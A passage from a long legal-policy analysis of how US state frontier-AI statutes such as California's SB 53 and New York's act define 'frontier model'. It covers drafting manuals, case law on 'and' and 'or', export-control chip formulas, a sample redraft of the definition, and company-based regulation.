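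The caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (harm to the community at large). Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies resembles a claim that it breached SB 53's duty to follow a published framework.

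An attorney general has good reason not to depend on SB 53 here, because a nuisance claim does not require proof that the statute's definitions are met. SB 53's incident-reporting duty covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the complaint's introduction describes neither. The attack would count as harm from a catastrophic risk only if it had met that definition's thresholds for casualties or damage. The duty to report a deceptive model does not apply during an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a test, and the state could reply that the test was not designed to elicit deception. The state would also have to prove that each experimental model had passed 10^26 training operations.

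The case may therefore end without a ruling on any of SB 53's definitions. A court is most likely to consider the compute threshold when a company near it denies having any duty, and New York may get such a case first. From January 2027, the state's office for frontier AI must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can then see which companies are missing and ask why.

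## What do legislative drafting offices advise, and do courts listen?

Drafting offices have long had rules about many of the problems that make AI statutes hard to read, such as undefined terms and lists with an unclear "or". Most American states publish their drafting manuals, and litigants sometimes cite them in court as evidence of what a statute means.

The *House Legislative Counsel's Manual on Drafting Style* (Hussey and Forstater, 1995) sets out the conventions of the office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives. The office issued a newer edition in 2022, and the Senate's drafting office has its own manual. The Texas Legislative Council's *Drafting Manual* (2025) covers definitions at greater length than the House manual.

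| Topic | Section of the House manual (1995) | Section of the Texas manual (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| "Means" and "includes" | 351(i)(6) | 3.07(b) |
| Artificial definitions, invented terms | 326(b) | 3.07(d) |
| Operative rules inside definitions | None | 3.07(e) |
| Where definitions go | 326(c) | 3.07(f) |
| Consistent wording | 102(d)(4)–(5) | 7.23 |
| Numbers | 351(b) | 7.03 and 7.04 |
| Singular and plural | 351(g) | 7.34 |

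The drafters treat most of these rules as flexible. Hussey and Forstater reject drafting from a cookbook, and the Texas Legislative Council compares a reader who hopes to learn drafting from a manual to a handyman who hopes to become a master carpenter from a do-it-yourself book. The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Colorado Legislative Drafting Manual* (2024) adds a warning from George Gopen, a Duke University writing professor, that people read a law to serve their own purposes. This warning applies to AI statutes because a company just above a compute threshold will read the definition in its own favor.

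### Choosing and defining a term

Drafters agree that "means" closes a definition and "includes" leaves it open. They also agree that nobody should write "means and includes", because that would make the definition both closed and open. One sentence can still use the two verbs separately. *Definitions and Interpretation Provisions*, a chapter of a Commonwealth drafting manual, gives the example of a "vessel", which means a ship, boat or other floating craft "and includes a hovercraft".

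Drafting advice differs on "includes, but is not limited to". The House drafters consider "but is not limited to" redundant and risky. The Texas Legislative Council considers it unnecessary because a Texas statute already provides that "includes" does not limit a list. However, in *More on Drafting Definitions in California Legislation* (2023), Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist who writes widely on drafting, recommends "includes, but not limited to" for adding to a word's usual meaning.

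The disagreement bears on whether Larch must count synthetic data. The California and New York provisions on the computing total use "shall include" without adding "but not limited to". The rulemaking section in New York's printed bill for the 2026 amendment does contain "including but not limited to". Larch could argue that New York's legislators wrote those words when they wanted an open list, so the computing list is closed. The House drafters warn about this mistaken inference. A court would probably reject it, since New York copied the computing provision from California and wrote the rulemaking section separately. But Larch could not make this argument if the phrase appeared nowhere in the act.

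The Texas manual also warns against giving a word a strained meaning. Its example defines a "statewide elected officer" to include members of the governing body of any city with more than 500,000 people. The Texas drafters call this "ludicrous" and would instead add a section that applies the same rules to local officials. The House drafters suggest inventing a term and defining it if the available words have too many unwanted associations.

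"Frontier model" was a natural label when only a few models had passed 10^26 operations, but it will become an artificial one if hundreds do. California's SB 1047 used "covered model", which has no ordinary meaning, so a developer could hardly argue, as the defendant did in the chemical weapons case, that the definition goes beyond what people normally understand by the term. British judges also look at the label when the definition is unclear. In *MacDonald v Dextra Accessories* (2005), Lord Hoffmann wrote that Parliament's choice of the defined term may help explain an ambiguous definition. However, legislators and the public can't tell from a neutral label what the bill regulates.

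### Rules hidden in definitions

The Texas Legislative Council tells drafters to keep operative provisions out of definitions. Its example is an imaginary licensing law for dancing masters. The bad version defines a "qualified person" as someone who is at least 18, has graduated from an accredited school and has completed an apprenticeship. The good version puts those requirements in a section on who may take the licensing exam, where an applicant would look for them.

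The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, which the Parliament, Council and Commission issue for people who draft EU legislation, also provides in guideline 14 that definitions should not contain independent rules. The AI Act largely follows this advice. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" in words, by comparison with the most advanced models, while the presumption based on 10^25 operations is in Article 51.

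SB 1047 broke the rule when it let the developer "reasonably" assess the cost of training. That wording gave the developer the first decision on whether the law applied to it, but readers would not expect to find such a power in what looked like a description of a model. The American 10^26 figure is a less serious case. It determines whom the law binds, but readers would look for it in the definition of a frontier model.

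Drafters also differ on where definitions belong. The House drafters put them after the main rules, unless there is a strong reason not to, so that readers see the law's message first. The Texas drafters usually put them at the beginning, and the EU guide does too. California and New York define their terms before stating any duties. The order should not affect how a court reads the words.

An exception in the opening words of a definitions section, such as the "unless the context requires otherwise" found in some statutes, matters much more. Hussey and Forstater generally advise against this phrase and prefer a specific cross-reference wherever a word has a different meaning. In a frontier-model act, a developer could cite the phrase when asking a judge to depart from the definition. New York's act simply gives the terms "the following meanings", and Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* presents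 similar wording as standard in California.

A drafter can also borrow a definition from another law by referring to it. In Texas, such a reference includes later amendments unless the legislature provides otherwise, so the Texas drafters recommend it only when the two laws should continue to match. New York and Illinois copied California's words instead of referring to them. If California lowers its threshold to 10^25, the threshold in the other two states will stay at 10^26 until their legislatures change it.

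### "And", "or" and the layout of a list

Reed Dickerson, an American law professor whose textbook both the House and Colorado offices recommend to their drafters, identified two ambiguities in the 1960s. "And" can be joint or several. A law on "text and image models" might cover only models that handle both (joint), or it might cover text models and also image models (several). "Or" can be inclusive or exclusive. A regulator that may "fine or suspend" a company might be allowed to do both (inclusive) or only one (exclusive). Dickerson observed that legal writers mostly use "and" in the several sense and "or" in the inclusive sense. Maurice Kirk went further in his 1971 article, *Legal Drafting: The Ambiguity of "And" and "Or"*, arguing that every use of either word carries some risk.

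Justice Gorsuch cited both writers in his *Pulsifer* dissent, but Dickerson's observation about "and" fits the majority opinion better. If "does not have A, B, and C" applies to each item separately, the defendant must lack every one, which is how the Supreme Court read the sentence. Pulsifer needed the items to be read jointly, so that only a defendant who had all three would be disqualified.

House drafters use two formats for a list set out on separate lines. In the first, the list follows a dash, and the next-to-last item ends with "and" or "or". In the second, the list follows a colon, each item ends with a period, and the introductory words must show whether the items apply together or separately. Congress used a dash in the provision at issue in *Pulsifer*, with "and" after the second item. That followed the House rules, but they do not address what "and" does after a negative. Writing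 "does not have any of the following" would have given the government's reading, while "does not have all of the following" would have pointed to Pulsifer's.

The California and New York drafters often used such introductory words, as in the three-part test for a foundation model. "Catastrophic risk" does not include a risk from "any of the following" sources. Although that phrase follows a negative, nobody could reasonably argue that a risk must come from every listed source to be excluded. Similar words would have settled the dispute over "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

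The New York bill also puts "and" or "or" before the last item of these lists, so it states twice how the items relate. That is harmless while the two agree, but if a later amendment adds an item and mistakenly changes the "and" to "or", a court will have to decide which to follow.

Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, often labels a section's conditions. The section may apply "if conditions A and B are met" and then state each condition in its own sentence. This takes more space, but the reader doesn't have to work out which words a negative or a trailing phrase applies to.

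Layout can also show whether a trailing phrase applies to a whole list or only to its last item. After an indented list, text that returns to the outer margin applies to the whole list, while text at the end of the last item seems to apply only to that item. Hussey and Forstater tell drafters who add text after an indented list to make sure it does not become part of the last paragraph. The New York bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" runs the deaths, the property damage and "arising from a single incident" together in one unbroken passage, so its layout does not show what the final phrase modifies. The autodialer definition in *Facebook v. Duguid* had the same weakness.

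Texas takes the opposite approach in its securities law. Under the Texas Government Code's *Applicability of Definitions; Construction of Certain Conjunctions* (2019), "and" may mean "or" and "or" may mean "and". This lets a court avoid enforcing a drafting mistake, but it also means companies can't rely on the conjunctions as written. If a frontier-model act contained such a clause and lacked the words "all of the following", a speech transcription model trained on broad data might count as a foundation model even though it does only one thing.

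### One word for one thing

Hussey and Forstater tell drafters to repeat the right word as often as they need it, even if the repetition is inelegant, because courts presume that a change of wording signals a change of meaning.

New York's 2026 amendment breaks this rule in its section on disclosure statements. Besides the undefined "large frontier model", the printed bill has other inconsistencies there:

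- The duty to file covers a model that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York "in whole or in part", but the penalty covers one operated "in part" in the state.
- The company that must file is a "large frontier developer" in one place and a "person", an "entity" or apparently an "owner" in others.
- The document is a "disclosure statement", then a "disclosure", and the filing becomes a "registration".

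A company that operates its model entirely within New York could argue that the daily penalty does not apply. It would probably lose, because a model that operates wholly in a state also operates partly there. The company's strongest support would be that the same section treats "in whole" and "in part" as alternatives.

The word "owner" could cause more trouble. A privately held developer must list anyone who formerly held at least 5% of "such owner or its predecessors". The bill has not mentioned an owner before this, so the phrase could mean the developer itself or the companies that own it. The two readings require different lists, and the state can fine a developer that files false information. The wording suggests the drafters adapted the passage from an older law on registering businesses and did not change every term. California's act has no disclosure statement, so New York could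 not have copied this section from it.

### Numbers, singulars and tenses

The House drafters prefer figures to words and advise against writing a number both ways, as in "sixty-five (65)". A careless amendment can change one version and not the other. New York's drafters write numbers in words, so the act refers to "fifty people" and "five hundred million dollars". They used figures for the compute threshold, which appears as "10º26" in the printed bill. If they had written that number both ways, the words would have shown the correct figure despite the misprint.

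Hussey and Forstater also recommend formulas, tables and diagrams where these help the reader. British drafters set out calculations as numbered steps, as in section 23 of the Income Tax Act 2007, which starts with total income and ends with the tax due. None of the American frontier-model definitions explains how to count operations. The European Commission supplied formulas, but in guidelines that do not bind the courts.

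The House Office of the Legislative Counsel prefers the singular, as in "A driver may not run a red light," because "Drivers may not run red lights" leaves room to argue that there is no violation until several drivers run several lights. General statutes usually provide that the singular includes the plural and vice versa, but drafters prefer not to rely on them. The singular matters in the frontier-model acts, which define a frontier model as "a foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with five models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations each therefore has no frontier model. If the acts referred to "foundation models" trained with that much computing, the state could try to add up the computing used for all five.

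Tense is the least obvious source of trouble. The House drafters want statutes written in the present tense, with any order of events stated explicitly rather than implied by the verbs. The state acts mix "was trained" with "initiated the training of", which caused the doubt about when a model becomes a frontier model. One advantage of the past tense is that it plainly covers models trained before the acts took effect.

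### What congressional drafters told researchers

Courts often justify the canons as descriptions of how legislatures write. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman tested this by interviewing 137 lawyers from both parties and both chambers who worked on drafting for Congress. Their survey had 171 questions, and they published the first results in 2013 as *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*.

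The lawyers' answers supported some canons. About 93% said drafters often or always aim to give a word the same meaning throughout a statute, as the House manual advises. Most also agreed that items in a list usually have something in common, although few knew the Latin names courts use for this idea.

Other canons had little support among the drafters surveyed. Only 18% said the rule against redundancy often or always holds. Drafters repeat themselves to be safe, and a senator or a lobbyist may insist on a particular word. Only 9% said drafters often or always aim for consistent meanings across the United States Code. More than half said they rarely or never use dictionaries when drafting. The doctrine most of them knew by name was *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled.

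The finding on redundancy supports the Court's remark in *Duguid* that Congress may have repeated itself to be safe. It is also a reason not to read much into the overlap between "oversight" and "supervision" in the AI acts. It is weaker evidence against the reasoning in *Pulsifer*, where one reading would have left a whole subparagraph without effect. A drafter may well add a redundant word to please someone, but is less likely to add a redundant numbered condition with its own threshold.

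The result on consistency across the Code weakens arguments that compare one statute with another. For example, Larch might argue that SB 53's silence on testing must be deliberate because California's AB 2013 counts testing as training. But the two acts had different sponsors and passed in different years. However, a single office, the Legislative Counsel, drafts California's bills, so its drafters may be more consistent than the many people who write federal law.

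Gluck and Bressman did not draw a random sample for their survey, and most of the people they interviewed worked for committees rather than for the professional drafting offices. People may also describe their habits as better than they are. But the answers on redundancy are easier to believe because they were unflattering to the lawyers who gave them.

The surveyed lawyers also considered legislative history the most important guide to a statute after its text. In line with that view, the House manual discourages statements of purpose in a bill and recommends putting them in the committee report. Some federal judges give committee reports little or no weight, so a drafter who follows this advice may be putting the best explanation of the law in a document those judges largely disregard.

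### Manuals in the Supreme Court

Federal judges have rarely used drafting manuals. *Interpreting by the Book* (2010), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, recounts that Justice Alito surprised a lawyer by asking about the House and Senate manuals at oral argument in *Carr v. United States*. Neither side had mentioned them, and they had appeared in only one earlier Supreme Court opinion.

That opinion was apparently *Koons Buick v. Nigh* (2004). A car buyer had won $24,192 from a dealer under a federal lending law that capped liability "under this subparagraph" at $1,000. The buyer argued that the cap applied only to the clause that contained it. The Court cited the manuals to show that Congress's drafters use "subparagraph" for a block of text marked with a capital letter, including all the clauses inside it, so the cap applied to the buyer too. The manuals were good evidence here because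 the dispute was over the meaning of a drafting label, which they define.

Thomas Carr, the defendant in the later case, was a sex offender who had moved from Alabama to Indiana before Congress made it a crime for sex offenders to travel between states and then fail to register. The statute applied to someone who "travels". Alito argued in dissent that the present tense was no evidence of whether the statute covered Carr's earlier move, because the manuals direct drafters to use the present tense for almost everything. The majority held that the statute did not cover travel before its enactment. It relied partly on a general federal statute, which carries more authority than a drafting manual. That statute provides that the present tense includes the future, but does not mention the past.

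In *United States v. Lopez* (2021), the Ninth Circuit cited the Senate manual to support reading "and" in the safety valve conjunctively, and it ruled for the defendant. But when the question reached the Supreme Court in *Pulsifer*, the dispute was about what "and" joined, and the manual's general advice on conjunctions did not settle that.

### The missing comma in Maine

*O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017) tested a state manual more directly. Maine exempted certain work from overtime pay, including the "storing, packing for shipment or distribution of" perishable foods. Oakhurst's drivers delivered dairy products but did not pack them. They had no right to overtime if "distribution" was a separate exempt activity, but the exemption did not cover them if the last activity in the list was packing, whether for shipment or for distribution.

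A comma after "shipment" would have settled the matter in the dairy's favour. The House manual requires a comma before the conjunction in a series, so that readers don't treat the last item as part of the one before it. Maine's manual instructs drafters to leave that comma out, and the dairy cited this to explain why it was missing. The drivers answered that the same manual warns drafters to take care when an item in a series has a modifier, as "packing for shipment" does.

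The dairy also pointed out that on the drivers' reading there was no "or" before "packing", the last item in the list. It said that "shipment" and "distribution" meant the same thing, so one would be redundant if both described packing. The drivers replied that a company ships goods through an outside carrier and distributes them itself. They added that the other activities in the list all ended in "-ing", which suggested that "shipment" and "distribution" were the purposes of packing.

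Judge Barron of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine, opened his opinion with "For want of a comma, we have this case." The court found no clear answer in the law's text, purpose or history. Because Maine's courts read wage laws generously to protect workers, the First Circuit ruled for the drivers and reversed a decision that had ended their claim. The dairy settled for $5 million in 2018. By then, Maine's legislature had rewritten the list with semicolons and changed "distribution" to "distributing", which made the exemption clearly cover delivery.

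The manual helped the dairy somewhat, because it gave a stylistic reason for the missing comma. But it could not show what the legislators meant, since Maine drafters following it could have written the same words with either meaning. The court then decided the case by applying a rule about whom to favour when the text is unclear.

### Whose conventions count

Amy Coney Barrett, then a law professor, made the main theoretical argument against this kind of evidence in *Congressional Insiders and Outsiders* (2017). On her account, a textualist judge reads a statute as an ordinary reader would, not as a participant in the legislative process would, so how drafters work is mostly irrelevant. Under this approach, Gluck and Bressman's findings do not discredit a canon if ordinary readers would apply it. A judge who is looking for the legislature's intention has more reason to care about the drafters'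 habits.

State courts are more open to drafting manuals than federal courts are, and some have used them to interpret their own statutes. The manuals are harder to apply to New York's frontier-model act because its drafters copied text from California's. A New York judge who consulted New York's conventions on "include" or comma placement would be applying them to sentences that California's drafters wrote. California's conventions would be better evidence of why the words are there, but New York's legislators never adopted those conventions. For the sections that New York added, including the one on disclosure statements, its own conventions are the natural ones to consult. But the drafters of that section ignored the basic rule of using one word for one thing, so a judge would have little reason to assume that they followed the others.

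## How could a frontier-model definition be written to leave less room for dispute?

California and New York define a frontier model in about 60 words, and Illinois adopted matching language. The definition leaves unclear whether synthetic data counts, when a model in training becomes a frontier model, and who has duties for a fine-tuned one. The redraft below answers these questions, using the drafting manuals' advice and some techniques from US export rules. It illustrates drafting choices and does not recommend a policy, so a legislature that wanted the opposite answers could use the same structure.

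### How export rules define an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) picks out these chips by their "total processing performance":

2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add computations a second) × (bits per operation), added up over all the processing units on the chip

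The strictest controls start at a score of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a figure that already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

Technical notes after the formula settle questions that lawyers would otherwise argue about. They explain that the factor of 2 follows the industry's convention for data sheets. A chip that scores differently at different precisions is given its highest score, and its speed is taken to be the highest the manufacturer claims. The notes also show the addition as an equation and include an example, in which a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

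A second test covers smaller chips that score at least 1,600 and have a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. A chip that scores 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so the strictest controls apply to it too. Without this test, a buyer could get the same computing power by using more small chips.

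### Redrafting the definition

The state acts use the phrase "a quantity of computing power", but engineers often use "computing power" to mean speed. Even *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) describes the 10^26 figure in California's SB 1047 as operations per second. The redraft refers only to a number of operations, and it puts the threshold in its own paragraph so that legislators can change it later by amending only that paragraph.

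> (a) "Frontier model" means a foundation model with more counted operations than the threshold.
>
> (b) The threshold is 10^26 (ten to the twenty-sixth power) operations. If the figure and the words differ, the words prevail.

House drafters avoid writing a number twice because an amendment might change only one version, and the last sentence of (b) guards against that. Writing the number in words is useful here because misprints of it are common. Besides the stray circle in New York's bill, a copy of a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 gives the threshold as "1026 floating point operations".

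The next paragraph defines the total.

> (c) A model's counted operations are the sum of all integer and floating-point operations in the activities that count under (d) to (f). A multiplication followed by an addition is two operations. An operation counts the same at any precision.

The word "sum" prevents a developer from arguing that each kind of operation has its own threshold. The second sentence specifies whether a multiply-and-add counts as one operation or two, a choice that can halve or double the total. The third sentence could be written differently. The export formula gives more weight to operations with more bits, and a legislature could do the same if it adjusted the threshold to match.

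> (d) Count each of the following:
>
> (1) training that produced any of the model's weights, including training by another person;
>
> (2) generating the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning;
>
> (3) generating data to train the model, including data that the developer discards, if the developer or an affiliate generated it.
>
> (e) Do not count any of the following:
>
> (1) training that produced none of the model's weights, such as an abandoned run or the training of a separate model that generated data under (d)(3);
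>
> (2) testing the model or running it for users;
>
> (3) repeating a calculation to save memory.
>
> (f) Any other activity counts only if it changes the model's weights.

Unlike the acts' open-ended "shall include," paragraph (f) gives a rule for activities that are on neither list. For example, transcribing videos does not count because it does not change any weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute threshold must resolve, and a test based on weights resolves most of them. If a run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the lost work does not count. An experimental technique that brings no improvement counts only if they keep the resulting weights. If one model discovers a better design for another, the first model's training does not count towards the second. The hardest case is a model that keeps learning from its users after release. Compute used to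 update its weights counts and compute used to answer users does not, but the redraft does not settle how to treat a single computation that does both.

"Each" works in (d) because the sentence is affirmative. After a negative, "any" is safer, as in (e). The phrase about human control in the neighbouring definition of "catastrophic risk" could be clarified in a similar way, to read "conduct with none of the following: meaningful human oversight, meaningful human intervention, or meaningful human supervision". "Without any one of the following" would still be open to dispute, because it could mean that one is missing or that all are.

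The start date comes next.

> (g) A model becomes a frontier model on the earliest of these days:
>
> (1) the day its counted operations exceed the threshold;
>
> (2) the day its main training run begins, if the developer has approved a plan that would exceed the threshold;
>
> (3) the day the developer approves such a plan after the run begins.
>
> If the developer cancels the plan before the count exceeds the threshold, the model stops being a frontier model.
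>
> (h) The main training run is the first run in which the developer plans to use more than one-tenth of the model's planned operations.

An approved plan is easier to prove than an intention, because companies keep records such as budgets and chip reservations. The one-tenth threshold in (h) prevents small test runs from starting the time period.

Under the current acts, a company can fine-tune another firm's model past the threshold without anyone becoming the resulting model's frontier developer. Paragraph (i) assigns the duties.

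> (i) A person who modifies another person's model is the frontier developer of the modified version only if that version is a frontier model and the person's own counted operations on it exceed one-tenth of the threshold.

This share is also a policy choice. SB 1047 used 3 × 10^25 operations, and the European Commission uses a third of the computing used to train the original model.

The last paragraph lets an agency change the number.

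> (j) The Department may replace the threshold by regulation so that it covers the most capable foundation models. The new threshold must be at least 10^25 (ten to the twenty-fifth power) and at most 10^27 (ten to the twenty-seventh power). It applies to main training runs that begin at least 12 months after the Department publishes it.

The word "replace" makes clear that the old figure no longer applies, a point California's proposed ballot initiative leaves in doubt. The stated aim and the limits make the delegation easier to defend in court, and the 12 months give developers notice.

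The statute also needs rules for estimating training operations, but these impose duties on developers and so belong outside the definition. One section could require developers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of data it processes, using formulas the Department publishes, and to record an estimate before the main training run. The penalties section could then include a margin of error.

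> A developer does not owe a penalty for treating a model as below the threshold if the developer's recorded estimate was reasonable and no more than 30 percent below the correct count. This protection ends when the developer learns that the count exceeds the threshold.

The margin protects honest mistakes without moving the threshold. It could cover a model of at most about 1.43 × 10^26 operations, because 70% of that is 10^26.

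The current acts have no cost test. A legislature that wanted one could multiply the chip-hours used for the counted operations by the hourly price for that type of chip, as listed in a table that a named agency publishes each quarter. For the 50.5 million chip-hours in the earlier example, a table price of $2.50 on the day the main run began gives a cost of $126 million. The developer could no longer choose among price surveys, although chip makers and cloud companies would lobby the agency over the table.

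### Four test cases

| Case | Current state definition | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Larch uses 8.7 × 10^25 operations on training and 2 × 10^25 on writing synthetic data | Disputed; Larch has the somewhat better argument that it is below the threshold | Frontier model, with 1.07 × 10^26 |
| A competitor trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations on text that its larger model, trained with 3 × 10^26, wrote using 10^25 | Probably not a frontier model | Not a frontier model, with 3 × 10^25 |
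| Birch fine-tunes Larch's published model, trained with 9 × 10^25, using 2 × 10^25 more | Probably a frontier model for which nobody has duties | Frontier model, and Birch is its frontier developer |
| Larch has used 4 × 10^25 operations in a run that it plans to finish at 2 × 10^26 | Disputed until the count passes 10^26 | Frontier model since the main run began |

Larch loses the first case only because the redraft lists synthetic data under (d). Moving it to (e) would give Larch an equally clear win. The second result hardly changes, because clearer wording does not raise the total counted for a distilled model. Legislators worried about such models would have to add the larger model's training to the list of what counts, or restore something like New York's separate test for distillation.

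The redraft also creates new disputes. Birch cannot apply it without knowing how many operations Larch used, and Larch may not publish the figure. If Larch had used 9.5 × 10^25 operations and Birch 9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26, but Birch would be below the one-tenth share, so nobody would have duties for the model. In the last case, Larch's management might avoid approving any plan above 10^26 operations until the run had almost reached that number.

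### Examples and official comments

A legislature could add the table's cases to the act as worked examples. The export rules for encryption products include some. One is an exercise bike with a built-in web browser, which is excluded if the browser performs the only encryption that would otherwise be controlled and would itself be exempt as a mass-market product.

Courts treat examples in an enacted text as part of the law, but an example may conflict with the provision it illustrates. Britain's Consumer Credit Act 1974 includes a schedule of examples, and the rest of the act prevails if they conflict. In Australia, a general statute allows an example to extend the provision it illustrates. Where no statute settles the conflict, judges try to reconcile the example with the provision. In a 1916 appeal from the Straits Settlements, a British colony that included Singapore, the Privy Council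 in London held that a court should reject a statutory illustration only in a very special case.

Official comments have less authority than a statute's text because legislatures usually don't enact them. The best-known American comments accompany the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings that every state has adopted at least in part. Courts usually follow these comments, partly to keep the states' laws uniform, but not when they contradict the enacted text. In *Bonanno v. Central Contra Costa Transit Authority* (2003), California's Supreme Court called a law revision commission's comments persuasive evidence of the Legislature's intent.

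A California judge would probably give considerable weight to comments on a frontier-model act if legislators had them when they voted, but a textualist federal judge might give them little. Putting examples in the statute itself would be safer, with a clause stating whether the example or the rule prevails if the two conflict, though a mistake in an enacted example would be harder to fix than one in a comment.

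### What precision costs

Paragraphs (a) to (j) are more than six times as long as the current definition. Longer rules are harder to follow, particularly for small companies. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully understand its 2022 chip rule, and that other firms would break it unknowingly or stop legitimate exports to be safe. The agency disagreed but simplified the calculation. Its 2023 text still has a mistake that a shorter one might have avoided. Several provisions refer to a fourth numbered note in the entry for chips, which has only three.

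Companies can also design products to stay under an exact limit. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, the 2022 US export limit covered only chips that reached both a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 for China, transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second, and Verdict quotes Nvidia as saying the chip met the government's "clear test". Nvidia then made the H800 from its newer H100, cutting the transfer rate by about half (Data Center Dynamics, *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*).

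In October 2023 the agency dropped transfer speed from the test. The A800 could do as much arithmetic as the A100, so it scored 4,992 and fell under the strictest controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which further controls could apply. In 2025 the government required a licence for it anyway.

Nvidia complied with the rules, since the A800 was slower at exchanging data with other chips. An AI developer might similarly reduce the number that the law counts while keeping the ability that legislators care about. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that a measure works less well once people aim for it. For example, a developer could train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and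 then give it more computing time to think about each answer, which the redraft does not count.

Detailed formulas also go out of date. In the 1990s, US export rules rated computers by "composite theoretical performance". The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced that measure with "adjusted peak performance", and the chip rules later added total processing performance. Changing a number is easier than replacing a formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the 2023 formula when it made certain more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, eligible for case-by-case review. These chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and an independent American laboratory must test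 samples before export.

A state legislature that enacted paragraph (d) would have similar trouble if developers adopted a training method the drafters had not foreseen. Paragraph (j) would not help, because it lets the agency change only the number. Letting the agency rewrite the lists too would solve that problem but leave companies less sure which of their activities counted.

#### When vagueness helps a bill to pass

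The largest drawback may be political. Every item in (d) and (e) favours some companies over others, and their lobbyists would know it. A vague phrase lets legislators who disagree vote for the same bill, and nearly all the congressional staff Gluck and Bressman interviewed named the need for consensus as a source of ambiguity.

For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 gave victims of workplace discrimination new rights to damages, but Congress could not agree whether these applied to cases already in court. A 1990 bill that expressly covered many such cases had failed after President George H. W. Bush vetoed it. The 1991 act provided only that it would take effect on enactment, unless it specified otherwise. Barbara Landgraf, who had sued over sexual harassment at a Texas factory, was appealing when the act passed. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court thought it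 highly probable that Congress had left the question to the courts, and it ruled against her. The compromise let the act pass, but litigants spent more than two years arguing over which cases it covered.

Legislators may have left "other material modifications" open in the frontier-model acts for the same reason. If so, a proposal to replace the phrase with exact lists would reopen negotiations. Agreement on the current scope was already difficult. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53.

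A government can also act without any definition. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". This lets officials respond to each new model, but developers cannot know in advance what will be allowed.

### Defining the company instead

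Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these counting questions by regulating large developers as whole companies, not model by model. Their illustrative text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, though the figure could change. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm operates. Medicines change little after approval, so regulators can assess each one separately.

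This approach fits the recent evidence better than a compute threshold does. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, but a company-based law could cover all of them. It could also cover risks that do not come from a particular model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a thief who steals a training method. Legislators also would not have to define a "new" model, because the company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its models.

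One objection is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Their sample text has no rule for combining the spending of related companies, but SB 53's phrase "together with its affiliates" could supply one.

The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend much less. According to AGORA, SB 53's findings state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for risks from developers behind the frontier, but they argue that the largest companies would still need their own rules. Maldonado, by contrast, wants frontier laws to stay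 focused on models.

A spending test would also bring back the disputes over "cost". If Larch rented chips at a discount, or paid for them in shares, it could argue about how much it had spent. If an engineer worked on both a chatbot and an advertising system, someone would have to divide her salary between them. The sample text also covers only research meant to produce abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and Larch could deny having that aim. These disputes would matter less than the ones over compute if the threshold were far from most companies' budgets. A company that spends $5 billion a year is covered under any accounting method, but one that spends $950 million has the same reason to argue as a developer at 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

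Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed approach, in which training one model above a compute threshold would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. SB 53 partly follows this approach, but most of its duties apply only to frontier models. If the transparency and incident-reporting duties covered all of a large frontier developer's foundation models, Larch would have to report on its newer model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. Nobody would then need an exact count of operations for each model, although at least one model would still have to pass the threshold.
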